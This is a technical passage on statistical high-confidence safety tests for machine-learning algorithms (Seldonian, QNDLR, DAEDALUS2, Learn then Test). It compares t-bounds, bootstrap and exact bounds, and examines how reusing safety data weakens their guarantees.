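Most outcomes aren't normally distributed, but by the central limit theorem, the average of many independent outcomes from one population with finite variance is approximately normal, whatever the shape of that population. High and low outcomes offset each other, so the shape of the population matters less as m grows. For example, the skewness of the average is the skewness of one outcome divided by √m. Meanwhile, s approaches the true standard deviation, so T approaches a standard normal variable and the failure probability approaches δ. UMass Amherst's tutorial justifies its safety test this way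 for "sufficiently large" m, though how large m must be depends on the population.

For the clinic's 60 harms in 800 cases, s is 0.263 and the margin is 1.5 percentage points. The upper bound is 9.0%, so the algorithm returns the rule it had rejected using Hoeffding's inequality.

The t-test improves on the best exact bound, 9.2%, by only 0.2 points, and its error rate is higher. It passes rules with up to 67 harms, two more than the binomial test. A rule with a harm rate barely above 10% would pass in about 6.8% of samples, more than the 5% the clinic allowed. The clinic could have calculated this figure in advance, because the harm rate determines the whole distribution of yes-or-no records, and worse rules pass less often. It couldn't do the same for costs or blood-sugar readings, because their mean doesn't determine their distribution.

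### From NDLR to QNDLR

Quasi-non-discriminatory linear regression (QNDLR) replaces Hoeffding's bound in NDLR with the t-bound. It keeps the 20%/80% data split, the pairing of applicants from the two groups, the two bounds at δ/2 each, and the option to return No Solution Found (NSF). Four things change.

1. The safety test computes t-bounds on the averages of Z and −Z, where Z is the difference between the two prediction errors in a pair.
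2. Candidate selection forecasts those bounds with the doubled margin of the standard design. NDLR didn't need the doubling as much, because Hoeffding's margin is the same for every line. The t-test's margin depends on an estimated spread, which the search can make look smaller than it is.
3. The user no longer supplies the range b. The pseudocode still uses b² in the score for lines that fail the forecast, apparently by oversight, but any large constant would do there, and the safety test doesn't depend on it.
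4. The user may supply a weight λ, which gives a variant called QNDLR(λ).

The last change addresses a side effect of hard limits. With plenty of data, NDLR and QNDLR tend to return lines whose gap is just under ε when a smaller gap would cost accuracy. A user who wants less discrimination than the limit allows can add a penalty to the objective with weight λ. Ordinary penalty methods are unsafe if the user picks a poor weight, but in QNDLR(λ) the safety test still stands behind the penalty. (The text describes a penalty on the gap between the groups. The pseudocode instead penalizes the average size of the individual differences Z, which stays well above zero even for a line with no gap.)

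On the simulated job applicants, the "quasi" algorithm, QNDLR, has a sounder guarantee than NDLR. The applicants' scores come from normal distributions, so for any fixed line Z is exactly normal and QNDLR's t-test is exact. The range that NDLR assumes is wrong unless someone clips the scores. With real students' grades, NDLR has the sounder guarantee, because grade averages do lie between 0 and 4 but nothing guarantees that they are normal. The label therefore has to describe an algorithm across the problems it will be used on.

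Accurate disclosure is also harder than it sounds. QNDLR's list of assumptions mentions an unusual estimator of the variance, but its pseudocode uses the ordinary one, which divides by m − 1, though the difference is negligible with hundreds of pairs. UMass Amherst's tutorial states the normality assumption beside the formula but then calls the resulting algorithm "Seldonian". The accompanying code page, *Safety Test*, correctly calls it quasi-Seldonian. The code on that page puts 40% of the data into candidate selection, a share the page describes as arbitrary.

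### The BCa bootstrap

The bootstrap replaces the normal curve with a distribution estimated from the data. It treats the sample as a stand-in for the population and draws new samples from it to see how much the average varies. Thomas and colleagues used a refined version in 2015, the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap, which Bradley Efron published in 1987. They wrote it for a lower bound on performance. Its mirror image gives the clinic an upper bound on harm:

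1. Draw 800 cases at random from the 800 safety cases, with replacement, so that some cases appear several times and others not at all. Compute the harm rate. Do this 2,000 times and sort the results.
2. Find the share of the 2,000 rates that lie below the observed rate, and convert it to the normal scale. This is the bias correction z₀. It is zero if the share is exactly one half.
3. Leave out each case in turn and compute the average of the rest, yᵢ. With ȳ for the mean of these averages, the acceleration is a = Σ(ȳ − yᵢ)³ / (6 [Σ(ȳ − yᵢ)²]^(3/2)). For a plain average this equals the sample's skewness divided by 6√m.
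4. Compute z = z₀ + (z₀ + 1.645) / (1 − a(z₀ + 1.645)), where 1.645 is the normal quantile for δ = 5%.
5. Convert z back to a percentile and read off the resampled rate at that position, interpolating between neighbours if necessary.

If z₀ and a are both zero, step 4 gives 1.645 and the bound is the 95th percentile of the resampled rates. When there is a long upper tail, a is positive, which moves the position to a higher percentile and raises the bound. For the clinic, a is about 0.019, and z₀ is about the same if resampled rates equal to the observed one count as half. These values move the position to about the 96th percentile and give an upper bound of 9.1%, which is between the t-bound and the exact bound.

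Thomas and colleagues chose BCa because the t-test can be needlessly cautious on their heavy-tailed returns, while BCa stayed close to the 5% target in a simulation with similar data. The bootstrap also works for many statistics that aren't averages. However, it has weaknesses in small samples. Resampled averages vary too little, by a factor of √((m − 1)/m), a shortfall of about 11% at five cases and a negligible one at 800. Hesterberg points out that BCa doesn't adjust for this. More importantly, a resample can contain only values from the original sample.

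### A rare disaster

Suppose a solution's cost is 100 with probability 1% and −0.5 (a small gain) otherwise. The user calls a solution unsafe if its mean cost is above zero. The mean here is 0.01 × 100 − 0.99 × 0.5 = +0.505, so the solution is unsafe.

The safety test has 100 samples. With probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, none of them contains a disaster. Every observed cost is then −0.5, so the t-test's upper bound is also −0.5 and the solution passes. The t-test failed in the same way for the small clinic that saw no harm. A single disaster would raise the bound to about 2.2, and the solution would fail. The algorithm therefore returns this solution about 37% of the time, more than seven times the user's δ of 5%.

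BCa does no better, because every resample of 100 identical values has the same average and the formula for *a* becomes zero divided by zero. Depending on how the programmer handled that case, the code either stops or returns an upper bound of −0.5. Hoeffding's inequality uses the range of 100.5, which adds a margin of 12.3 and gives an upper bound of 11.8, so the algorithm returns NSF.

A larger sample would fix this example, but for any sample size there is some population on which the t-test fails. With 299 samples, the chance of seeing no disaster drops below 5%. But if the disaster is ten times rarer and ten times as severe, the mean is still about +0.5, and 100 samples contain no disaster 90% of the time.

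This is consistent with the central limit theorem, which describes one population at a time. In *Can we have it all?* (2025), Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch distinguish two kinds of large-sample guarantee. Under a pointwise guarantee, the error rate approaches δ for each population, but the sample size needed may differ between populations. Under a uniform guarantee, one sample size is enough for every population in the class. As usually applied, the central limit theorem gives only a pointwise guarantee, but the Seldonian condition has to hold at the sample size the user has.

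The same paper describes a compromise between exact and approximate bounds, which widens the ordinary interval by enough to cover the worst possible error of the normal approximation. The result is valid at every sample size, and the widening shrinks to zero as the data grow. The user has to supply a limit on the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are relative to the spread, but does not have to assume that outcomes are bounded. The disaster solution has a kurtosis of about 98, so a user who set the limit at 10 would have wrongly ruled it out.

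For yes-or-no outcomes, Derumigny and colleagues prove that if the outcome's rate can be anything between 0 and 1, no method can be valid at every sample size and also have an error rate that approaches δ uniformly. Clopper and Pearson's bound is valid at every sample size, but its error rate is sometimes well below δ.

### The direction of skew

A long tail can make a t-bound too cautious or too optimistic, depending on whether the user needs an upper or a lower bound. This happens because the average and the standard deviation depend on the same few extreme values.

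When costs have a long upper tail, a t-based upper bound on the mean cost fails with probability greater than δ. If a sample contains too few large costs, its average and standard deviation are both too low. The bound adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average, so the two errors compound. A t-based lower bound on the mean of a reward with the same kind of tail fails with probability less than δ. If a sample contains too many large rewards, its average is too high, but so is its standard deviation, and subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation partly cancels the error.

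Hesterberg describes the same effect using the t statistic, T. When the population is skewed upwards, T is skewed downwards, by twice as much as the sample average is skewed upwards. The correlation between the sample's average and its spread doesn't weaken as the sample grows. A nearly normal average is therefore weaker evidence that the t-test is accurate than it seems.

The 2015 paper defends the t-test for importance-weighted returns, which are never negative and occasionally huge. With such returns, the t-test's lower bound on the mean tends to err on the safe side. Thomas and colleagues warn that this is not guaranteed, and it doesn't carry over to constraints on harm.

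The 2019 Seldonian reinforcement-learning algorithm, for example, compares a new policy with the old one on a user-defined score r′, and it needs a lower bound on the new policy's average score. One suggested definition sets r′ to −1 if something undesirable happened and 0 otherwise. After importance weighting, most values are zero and a few may be large and negative. A sample that misses these rare negative values can make the lower bound too high. Adding 1 to every score makes harmless outcomes count as 1 and undesirable ones as 0. This doesn't change the constraint, which depends only on the difference between the two policies' average scores. But the weighted values can no longer be negative, and the long tail is now on the positive side, where it makes the lower bound cautious.

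### How fast the error shrinks

The Berry–Esseen theorem puts a limit on how far an average can be from normal. Let β be the average cubed distance of an outcome from its mean, measured in standard deviations. For n independent outcomes, the probability that the standardized average falls below any given point differs from the normal value by at most

C β / √n.

The error thus shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as much data. Carl-Gustav Esseen showed that the constant C can't be smaller than about 0.4097, and a value of 0.4690 is known to work for every n. *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True* (He and Cheng, 2026) proves that 0.4097 works for all sufficiently large samples, but the threshold is a number with about 43 quadrillion digits, so the result isn't yet useful in practice. For outcomes that take only two values, Schulz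 had already proved that 0.4097 works for every sample size.

For a clinic rule with a 10% harm rate, β is 2.7, and the maximum error with 800 cases is 4.0 percentage points. For the disaster solution with 100 samples, β is 9.9 and the maximum error is 40 points, which is large enough to allow the failure described above. The user can't compute either maximum from the data alone, because β is a property of the population.

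These limits apply to an average whose true standard deviation is known. The t-test uses an estimate instead, so it needs separate theorems. Pinelis (2011), in *On the Berry-Esseen bound for the Student statistic*, derived limits for the t-statistic with explicit constants. *Nonuniform Berry-Esseen bounds for Studentized U-statistics* (2023) gives another limit with two terms. The main term again shrinks as 1/√n and grows with the third moment, and the second vanishes exponentially.

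Berry–Esseen limits cover the worst case and don't give a direction. An Edgeworth expansion estimates the actual error by adding a correction for skewness to the normal curve. With Φ and φ for the normal distribution function and density, Hesterberg gives

Pr(T ≤ x) ≈ Φ(x) + κ (2x² + 1) φ(x), where κ = skewness / (6√n).

At δ = 5%, this means that a t-based upper bound fails with a probability of about

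5% + 11% × skewness / √n.

A harm rate of 10% gives a skewness of 2.7, so the formula predicts 6.0% for the clinic's 800 cases. The true figure was 6.8%, and most of the difference arises because the number of harms is always a whole number.

The approximation gets relatively worse as the user asks for more certainty. At δ = 0.5%, the same formula predicts a failure rate of 0.82% for the clinic, which is nearly two thirds above δ. At δ = 5%, the predicted rate is only about a fifth above δ. This matters for algorithms that divide δ among many constraints or tests, because each one gets only a small share.

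Skewness slows the convergence. For exponentially distributed data, whose skewness is 2, Hesterberg estimates that a 95% t-interval needs about 5,000 observations before the rate at which it misses the true mean on each side is within a tenth of the intended 2.5%. With 1,664 repair times from the telephone company Verizon, the interval fell entirely below the true mean about 3.5% of the time.

A simple correction helps a great deal. The skewness-adjusted upper bound is

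U = (observed mean) + (s / √m) × (t + κ(1 + 2t²)),

with κ estimated from the sample. It reduces the error from the order of 1/√n to the order of 1/n, and on exponential data it meets Hesterberg's standard with about 220 observations. The bootstrap-t, which estimates the distribution of T by resampling, needs about 100. For the clinic, the adjusted bound is 9.1%. Neither method would have caught the disaster, since a sample of identical costs shows no skewness.

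### Checking the tails

Hesterberg rejects the textbook rule that thirty observations are enough if the data aren't too skewed. Because the t-test relies on the distribution of the average, he recommends resampling the data and plotting the bootstrap averages against a normal curve, rather than looking at a histogram of the outcomes. He then recommends doing the same for T, where the skew is stronger. Even a slight bend in these plots matters, because no further averaging will smooth it out. People judge such plots badly by eye, so the last step is to calculate the effect on the error rate, for instance with the formula above.

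The clinic should run these checks on its candidate data, since it has to choose its bound before it sees the safety data.

All of these checks depend on the tail having appeared in the sample. To account for disasters that haven't happened yet, the user needs outside knowledge to estimate the worst plausible cost. The user then calculates how often that cost would have to occur to make the solution unsafe, and multiplies that frequency by the number of safety cases. If the result is below about 3, a sample from an unsafe solution has more than a 5% chance of containing no disasters, and a t-test that passes such a sample can't provide its stated guarantee. In the clinic example, the result is 80. In the disaster example, a frequency of just under 0.5% is enough to make the solution unsafe, so 100 samples give a result of 0.5, and the user would need about 600 to reach 3. But a user who knows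 the worst possible cost also has the information needed for an exact bound.

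## The case for testing again on data already used

Exact and approximate bounds both get narrower as the safety set grows, but the standard design uses each safety case for only one test, so anyone who wants to keep improving a system needs new cases for every test. Suppose the clinic collects cases in batches of 1,000 and sets aside 800 from each as safety data. If it discards those 800 after every test, a rule with a true harm rate of 8.8% passes the exact binomial test only about 27% of the time. If it could use all 4,000 safety cases collected by the fifth batch, the same rule would pass about 82% of the time. Thomas and colleagues wanted this gain for reinforcement learning, where a single data point can be one customer's whole series of visits to a website. In 2015 they recommended an algorithm that keeps its old safety data, even though their proof covered only a version that discards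 them.

### Four ways to reuse safety data

The clinic might search all 1,000 cases for a good rule and then test the rule it picks on the same 1,000. The validity proof first holds the candidate data fixed, which determines the candidate but leaves the safety data random. When the same cases serve as both, fixing the candidate data also fixes the test result, so there is no fresh sample for step 2 of the proof.

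The clinic might instead use the candidate data to pick several rules, test them all on the 800 safety cases, and adopt the best of those that pass. Steps 1 and 2 still hold for each rule, because the clinic picked them all without using the safety data. Step 3 fails because it assumes that an unsafe rule can be returned only if one particular bound is wrong, whereas now an error in any of several bounds is enough.

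A clinic that gets No Solution Found (NSF) may try again with another rule. Step 4 counts NSF as safe because the old rule then stays in place. If the clinic keeps trying until a rule passes, NSF is no longer the final outcome, and the errors of all the later tests count too.

The last kind of reuse is harder to notice. After adopting a new rule, the clinic collects its next cases under that rule and trains the next candidate on some of them. The clinic used the old safety data to decide whether to adopt the rule, so those data influenced the new records and, through them, the next candidate. If the clinic tests this candidate on the old safety data as well as the new, step 2 fails, even though the search never used any safety cases.

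### Twenty candidates on one safety set

The union bound's 10% is the worst case for two unsafe rules tested on the same data. The error rate is 9.75% if the two tests err independently and 5% if they always err together.

With more candidates, the correlation between their results matters much more. Suppose the clinic tests twenty rules, each with a harm rate barely above 10% and a 5% chance of passing. If we treat the average results as normally distributed, the chances that at least one rule passes are as follows.

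| Correlation between any two rules' results | Chance that at least one unsafe rule passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 34% |
| 0.9 | 14% |
| 1 | 5% |

The first figure is 1 − 0.95²⁰. The correlation is 1 when all twenty rules harm exactly the same cases, which amounts to testing one rule twenty times. Variants of a single model often make many of the same mistakes, so the true figure may be well below 64%. The clinic can estimate the correlation from its candidate data, but the guarantee has to hold without that estimate.

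Correlation doesn't change the average number of errors, which is the number of tests times the error rate of each, as Dale, Rodu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Reuse and the Long Shadow of Error*. For the twenty rules, the average is one error per data set. With perfect correlation, 95% of data sets produce no errors and 5% produce twenty. In one of the paper's examples, researchers compare ten treatments with the same control group. The results have a correlation of one half, and the variance of the number of errors is about 2.3 times what it would be for independent tests.

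Dale and colleagues conclude that the chance of at least one error is the wrong thing to minimize when many research groups share a data set, because it is lowest when the errors all occur together. But a single Seldonian algorithm returns only one solution, so it does no more damage if twenty unsafe candidates pass than if one does, and correlation between the candidates makes it safer. Dale and colleagues' concern would apply if twenty clinics each tested their own rule on one public data set, since one unlucky data set could lead all twenty to adopt unsafe rules.

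### Trying again after No Solution Found

How much a retry adds to the risk of adopting an unsafe rule depends on what the clinic learns from the failure. Suppose the clinic uses the candidate data to list k rules in order, tests them one by one on the same 800 cases, and adopts the first that passes. Its chance of adopting an unsafe rule is at most kδ, just as if it had tested all k at once. The first rule's failure doesn't help the clinic find a second rule that suits the safety data, because the second rule was already on the list.

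The error limit kδ, with k = 2, no longer holds if the clinic uses the safety data to find out why the rule failed and then revises it. The binomial test allows at most 65 harms in 800 cases. Suppose a rule with a true harm rate above 10% shows 72. The clinic examines those 72 cases, notices odd details in ten of them, and adds exceptions that handle those ten correctly. The revised rule shows 62 harms and passes. If the odd details rarely occur in new patients, the true harm rate has hardly changed.

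A third clinic might keep the same rule and wait for more data. It tests the rule on 800 cases, adds 800 more if the rule fails, tests it on all 1,600, and so on. This raises the chance of passing an unsafe rule, even though the rule never changes and every case is new when it arrives. An ordinary confidence bound is valid for a sample size chosen in advance, but this clinic stops at whichever size gives a pass. If each test has a 5% error rate by itself, a rule barely over the limit will pass at some point about 8% of the time with two tests and about 13% with five. The betting bounds that stay valid under repeated checks avoid this problem.

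Fresh safety data for every retry would make each test valid, but it wouldn't keep the overall chance of an error at δ. A clinic that tests twenty barely unsafe rules on twenty separate sets of 800 cases still has a 64% chance of adopting one of them.

### DAEDALUS and DAEDALUS2

Thomas and colleagues built DAEDALUS, their 2015 algorithm for repeated policy improvement, around the batch algorithm that selects and tests one candidate policy. They named it after Icarus's father, who told him to be careful. The user supplies four inputs: the old policy π₀, the minimum acceptable performance, δ, and the number β of trajectories to collect in each round.

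1. Lines 1 and 2 start a list of approved policies that contains only π₀, and create an empty training set and an empty safety set.
2. Lines 4 and 5 use the training set to predict how well each approved policy performs, and choose the best.
3. Line 6 runs that policy to collect β trajectories. One fifth of them, rounded up, go into the training set and the rest into the safety set.
4. Line 7 selects a candidate using the training set and tests it on the safety set.
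5. Lines 8 to 11 check whether the candidate passed and whether its predicted performance is better than that of every approved policy. If so, the algorithm adds it to the list and empties the safety set.

The loop then returns to line 4. With β = 50, each round adds 10 trajectories to the training set and 40 to the safety set.

DAEDALUS2 differs in two ways. It never empties the safety set, so old safety trajectories count in every later test. It also uses both sets, and not only the training set, to predict which approved policy performs best. (The 2015 paper describes the first change as removing line 12, but that line only closes the "if" block. Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, reprint the algorithm and correct this to line 11.)

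Thomas and colleagues drew a diagram of the problem this creates. In round 1, π₀ produces a training batch and a safety batch. The training batch determines the first candidate, and the safety batch determines whether it passes. That result determines which policy runs in round 2, and that policy produces the second training batch. Both training batches then determine the second candidate, which DAEDALUS2 tests on both safety batches. The first safety batch has therefore influenced the second candidate and is also used to test it. Thomas and colleagues compare this to choosing a hypothesis based on an experiment and then testing it on the same data. The estimates of the candidate's performance may then be biased, so even an exact bound loses its guarantee.

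They argue that reusing old safety data only slightly biases the algorithm towards policies that will pass a test on those same data, while the gain is large because the safety set grows in every round. They expected the excess caution of their exact bound to "far outweigh" the error from reuse. In their simulations, DAEDALUS2's error rates stayed far below 5%.

Reusing data gives DAEDALUS2 a larger safety set, though the paper slightly overstates the gain by saying that DAEDALUS always tests on β trajectories. Only four fifths of each batch go into the safety set, and DAEDALUS lets that set grow until it accepts a policy. But when β is 50, DAEDALUS has only 40 trajectories for its first test after an acceptance, while DAEDALUS2 would have 720 after 18 rounds. A margin that shrinks with the square root of the sample size would be about four times smaller with 720 trajectories than with 40.

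With an exact bound, DAEDALUS2 keeps its guarantee until the first change of policy. Until then, π₀ collects all the data regardless of the test results, so the safety data start to influence candidates only once one has been accepted.

### One round or all rounds

Thomas and colleagues state their guarantee for DAEDALUS per round: in each round, the probability of adding an unsafe policy is at most δ. A user may care more about the probability of adding an unsafe policy in any round. If every round has fresh safety data, the union bound limits that probability over k rounds to

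min(1, kδ).

The 2015 paper gives the upper bound for k rounds as min(1, 2δ), which must be a misprint because it doesn't depend on k. The 2019 supplement by Thomas and colleagues gives min(1, kδ) for running a batch algorithm k times, and Theocharous and colleagues print the same formula in their version of the passage. With δ = 5% and ten rounds, the misprinted formula gives 10%, while the correct bound is 50%.

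The ceiling reaches 100% at twenty rounds. In the mountain-car experiments, 900 trajectories at β = 50 meant 18 rounds, so the ceiling was 90%. The 2015 advice is to make β as small as computing time allows, which lets the algorithm switch to a better policy sooner, but it also means more tests for the same amount of data. (Taken literally, the pseudocode would fail at β = 1, the value that the paper calls ideal. One fifth of 1, rounded up, is 1, so every trajectory would go into the training set.)

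The distinction also limits DAEDALUS2's guarantee for the period before the first policy change. Each test in that period has an error rate of at most δ. But if the algorithm first accepts a policy in round 15, it has had fifteen chances to make a mistake, and the upper bound on the probability that it has accepted an unsafe policy by then is 75%. The actual probability is probably much lower, because each test includes all the data from the previous ones, so the results are strongly correlated.

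Even DAEDALUS's per-round guarantee needs a qualification, because the algorithm keeps its safety data after an NSF. Suppose the first candidate is safe but tends to fail on the data sets that make the second candidate look safer than it is. The algorithm tests the second candidate on fresh data if the first passes, but reuses the misleading data if the first fails. The probability of accepting an unsafe policy in round 2 can then exceed δ, though never 2δ. This requires two candidates that do well on opposite kinds of data, which is unlikely when both come from the same search. Emptying the safety set after every test would prevent the problem, but would limit each test to one batch of data.

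For some users, limiting the probability of error in each round is enough. Over 100 rounds at δ = 5%, an algorithm adds an unsafe policy in at most five rounds on average. The harm depends on how long each unsafe policy stays in use. In DAEDALUS, an unsafe policy is one that performs too poorly. The algorithm compares the predicted performance of all approved policies in every round, so a bad policy will usually be replaced as data accumulate. These comparisons don't protect against other kinds of harm. A policy that earns more clicks by misleading customers could rank first indefinitely, since DAEDALUS never retests approved policies for safety.

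A user who can't tolerate even one unsafe policy needs a limit on the probability of ever deploying one, across all runs. In 2019, Thomas and colleagues described an extension that would keep this probability at or below δ, perhaps over an unlimited number of runs. They left open how such an algorithm should reuse its candidate and safety data from one run to the next.

### How large the bias can get

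Thomas and colleagues give no upper limit for the bias in DAEDALUS2, but a rough one is easy to derive. Thomas explains in his dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), that the policy for round 2 is either the old one or the first candidate, depending on the safety test. The first safety batch therefore affects only which of two possible second candidates is tested. Each of the two is determined by the training data alone, so the error rate in round 2 is at most 2δ.

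If the safety data influence later candidates only through whether earlier ones passed or failed, the number of possible candidates doubles with each round. The ceiling is 10% in round 2, 20% in round 3 and 80% in round 5, and it exceeds 100% from round 6. (DAEDALUS2 also uses safety data to rank the approved policies, which adds further possibilities from round 3 onwards.) To come near these ceilings, the algorithm would have to respond to each result by choosing almost exactly the candidate that looks most misleadingly safe on the old data, and no part of DAEDALUS2 is designed to do that. The defence is therefore reasonable when there are only a few rounds and the feedback is this weak.

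The case for reusing safety data is weaker once a mistake has happened. Suppose a rule with a harm rate barely above 10% passes the clinic's binomial test on 800 cases. This happens about 4% of the time, typically because the rule harmed about 62 cases instead of the expected 80. The clinic then trains a slightly different rule that harms almost the same cases, collects 800 new safety cases, and tests the new rule on all 1,600. The first 800 cases still make the rule look too safe, so it passes about 40% of the time, compared with 4% or 5% on fresh cases alone. An algorithm that keeps its old safety data after a mistake is therefore more likely to repeat the mistake.

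The argument from excess caution depends on which bound the algorithm uses. The Hoeffding test is so cautious that the clinic could test 5,000 barely unsafe rules on the same data and still have less than a 5% chance of approving any of them. With the binomial test, the chance of approving a single such rule is most of the allowed 5%, so if the clinic tested twenty and the results were independent, at least one would pass more than half the time. Thomas and colleagues justified DAEDALUS2 by the looseness of their exact bound, but they also ran it with the t-test and the bootstrap. Recent exact bounds remove much of that slack too, so a user who switches to a tighter bound loses the protection against reuse that the slack happened to provide.

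In the experiments, the minimum performance stayed fixed at the estimated performance of the initial policy. After a few real improvements, new candidates are usually well above that minimum, so a small bias in the test won't make an unsafe one pass. The paper also suggests a user might raise the minimum to the estimated performance of the best policy so far. Every new candidate would then be close to the minimum again, and a small bias could decide whether it passes.

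Reuse is most dangerous when a strong optimizer has direct access to the safety data. A rule with a true harm rate of 12%, two percentage points over the clinic's limit, passes the binomial test in about one of every 4,000 samples. If the clinic searches 10,000 such rules on the safety data and their results are independent, it has a 92% chance of finding at least one that passes. A flexible enough model can pass without luck by learning to recognize each of the 800 recorded patients and treating them all correctly. It will then show no harms in the data, however many other patients it harms. The exact bound for zero harms in 800 cases is below 0.4%, but here it gives no information about the true harm rate.

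Many real procedures fall between one pass-or-fail result per round and an unrestricted search. For example, a developer might see the exact bound after each failed test, adjust the model and test it again. Even if the developer never trains on the safety data, dozens of such adjustments amount to a slow search on them. The 2019 reinforcement-learning algorithm of Thomas and colleagues tests all its candidates on the same data, but it fixes their number in advance and divides δ among them. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) also uses the same data to learn and evaluate policies, with the aim of providing probabilistic guarantees. DAEDALUS2 does not correct for reuse, so its user has to judge how much the old safety data have influenced each new candidate.

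## Methods that reuse data and correct for it

Unlike DAEDALUS2, some methods make the test strict enough to account for the reused data, which keeps the error rate at or below δ. They are worth using when the stricter test is less of a drawback than having to get fresh data.

### Twenty-seven candidates and one data set

The 2019 reinforcement-learning algorithm of Thomas and colleagues doesn't split its data. The user supplies l candidate solutions before the algorithm receives any data. In the diabetes example, an automatic tiling scheme laid out 27 candidates, each covering a quarter of the range of settings that the existing insulin calculator drew from.

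1. For each constraint, it computes an upper bound on the current policy's average score, using all the records. A higher score means less undesirable behaviour.
2. For each candidate, it computes a lower bound on the same score from the same records, reweighted by importance sampling.
3. It marks a candidate as safe if the candidate's lower bound is at least as high as the current policy's upper bound on every constraint.
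4. It returns the marked candidate with the best predicted performance, or NSF if it has marked none.

Each constraint involves l + 1 bounds, one for each candidate and one for the current policy, and each bound has an error rate of δ/(l + 1). By the union bound, all the bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. When they do, every marked candidate is safe, so step 4 can choose among them in any way, even by reusing the same records.

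With 27 candidates and δ = 5%, each bound is set at an error rate of 0.18%. The algorithm is quasi-Seldonian because it uses t-tests, which are least accurate at such small error rates. For 1,000 yes-or-no records with a 10% harm rate, the Edgeworth formula predicts that an upper bound set at 0.18% fails about 0.32% of the time. With 28 such bounds, the chance that at least one fails would be at most 9%.

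### When the union bound beats a split

Suppose the limit on harm is a known number, so that only the candidates need bounds. With n cases and a fraction r of them held back for testing, Hoeffding's margin for a single candidate is b √(ln(1/δ) / 2rn). Testing l candidates on all n cases gives each one a margin of b √(ln(l/δ) / 2n). The second margin is no wider than the first if ln(l/δ) ≤ ln(1/δ)/r, which rearranges to

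l ≤ δ^(−(1/r − 1)).

At δ = 5%, the union bound does at least as well as an 80% safety set only for up to 2 candidates, and as well as a 50% safety set for up to 20. If the algorithm must also estimate the current policy's score, the split version needs two bounds, and the break-even points rise to 4 and 79 candidates.

The clinic's exact binomial test gives a similar result. With two candidates and all 1,000 cases, a rule passes with up to 81 harms, or 8.1%, the same rate as 65 harms in 800. With twenty candidates, the limit drops to 73 harms, or 7.3%.

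The comparison depends on the number of candidates tested as well as the margin. Suppose twenty candidates all have a true harm rate of 8.8%. A split tests one, which passes about 27% of the time. The union bound method tests all twenty, each with only a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 64% if their results are independent and 14% if the correlation between any two is 0.9. So the union bound method is more likely than a split to have a candidate pass when the candidates differ from one another, and less likely when they are near copies.

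Using all 1,000 cases also helps the clinic choose a rule. With only the 200 candidate cases, an estimated harm rate of 8.8% has a standard error of 2 percentage points, so the clinic can hardly distinguish two rules whose harm rates differ by one point. With all 1,000 cases, the standard error falls to 0.9 points.

The correction requires candidates that don't depend on the data. If the clinic trains twenty rules on its own records and then tests them on those same records, l is the number of rules that the training could have produced, not 20. Thomas and colleagues recommend the method mainly for users who have a few ideas about how to improve the current policy.

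### Infinitely many candidates

The number of candidates can be very large, but the margin depends on it only through its logarithm. With 1,000 cases, Hoeffding's margin is 5.5 percentage points for twenty candidates, 7.0 for a thousand and 9.2 for a million. A line has two coefficients, and a computer that stores each in 32 bits can represent 2⁶⁴ different lines. The margin that covers all of them is 15.4 points, which is wider than the clinic's limit of 10%. With 10,000 cases it would be 4.9 points, and the clinic could search every line without splitting its data.

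**Uniform convergence** bounds do this without relying on how a computer stores numbers. They count the different patterns of harm that the solutions can produce on a given set of cases, since two rules that treat every case alike count as one. Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed in 1971 that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every solution's true rate is within

√(8 ln(4Π(2n)/δ) / n)

of its observed rate, where Π(2n) is the largest number of patterns possible on 2n cases. For many classes of rules, Π grows like a power of n, and the margin shrinks to zero as data accumulate. A network that can memorize every recorded patient can produce all 2²ⁿ patterns, and its margin never shrinks.

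The constants in the formula make the margin wide. If the clinic's rules differ only in the cutoff they apply to one risk score, Π(2n) is only 2,001 for 1,000 cases, yet the margin is 31 points. A much smaller margin is available if raising the cutoff can only add harms, a structure the formula does not use. The harm rate then behaves like a cumulative distribution function, and by a sharp inequality that Massart proved in 1990, the ordinary Hoeffding margin for a single rule, 3.9 points, holds for every cutoff at once. The clinic can look at all its data and choose any cutoff without widening the margin, provided the risk score was not built from those data.

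**PAC-Bayes** bounds charge for how far the data move the algorithm from its starting point. The user first chooses a prior P, a probability distribution over solutions that doesn't depend on the data. After seeing the data, the algorithm returns another distribution, Q, and draws a solution from it for each new case. For losses between 0 and 1, a standard version says that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

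(average true loss) ≤ (average observed loss) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n).

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from P. With 1,000 cases, the margin is 6.0 points if Q equals P and 9.3 points if the divergence is 10. If P is uniform over l solutions and Q puts all its probability on one of them, the divergence is ln l and the result is close to the union bound. A network with millions of parameters can therefore have a useful margin if P is already close to Q. Users often get such a prior by training on part of the data, which again requires splitting the data.

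The guarantee covers the average over Q, so an individual solution drawn from Q may be unsafe. This limitation was acceptable for the 2019 reinforcement-learning algorithm because its solutions are already distributions over policies.

### Learn then Test

A compromise is to train the model on separate data and reuse only the safety data. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) uses "calibration data" to choose one or a few settings of an already trained model, such as the probability above which it reports a tumour. The goal is for the risk of the chosen setting to be at most α with probability at least 1 − δ, which is the Seldonian condition in other notation.

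1. List the possible settings λ₁, …, λ_N. For each one, the hypothesis to reject is that its risk exceeds α.
2. Compute a p-value for each setting, which limits the chance of results this good if the setting were unsafe.
3. Apply a procedure that keeps the chance of approving even one unsafe setting at or below δ.
4. Choose any approved setting, by any criterion, on the same data if convenient. If there are none, return nothing.

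For losses between 0 and 1, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the smaller of a Hoeffding-type p-value and a binomial p-value multiplied by e (about 2.72). This method gives the clinic's 60 harms in 800 cases a p-value of 2.4%, compared with 0.9% from the exact binomial test. If step 3 divides δ by the number of settings, the clinic's rule would pass with up to two settings using the first p-value and up to five using the exact binomial one.

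Fixed-sequence testing lets step 3 avoid dividing δ. The user orders the settings before seeing the calibration data, usually from most to least cautious. The algorithm tests each in turn at the full δ and stops at the first failure. It can approve an unsafe setting only if it first approves the earliest unsafe one in the order, and the probability of that is at most δ.

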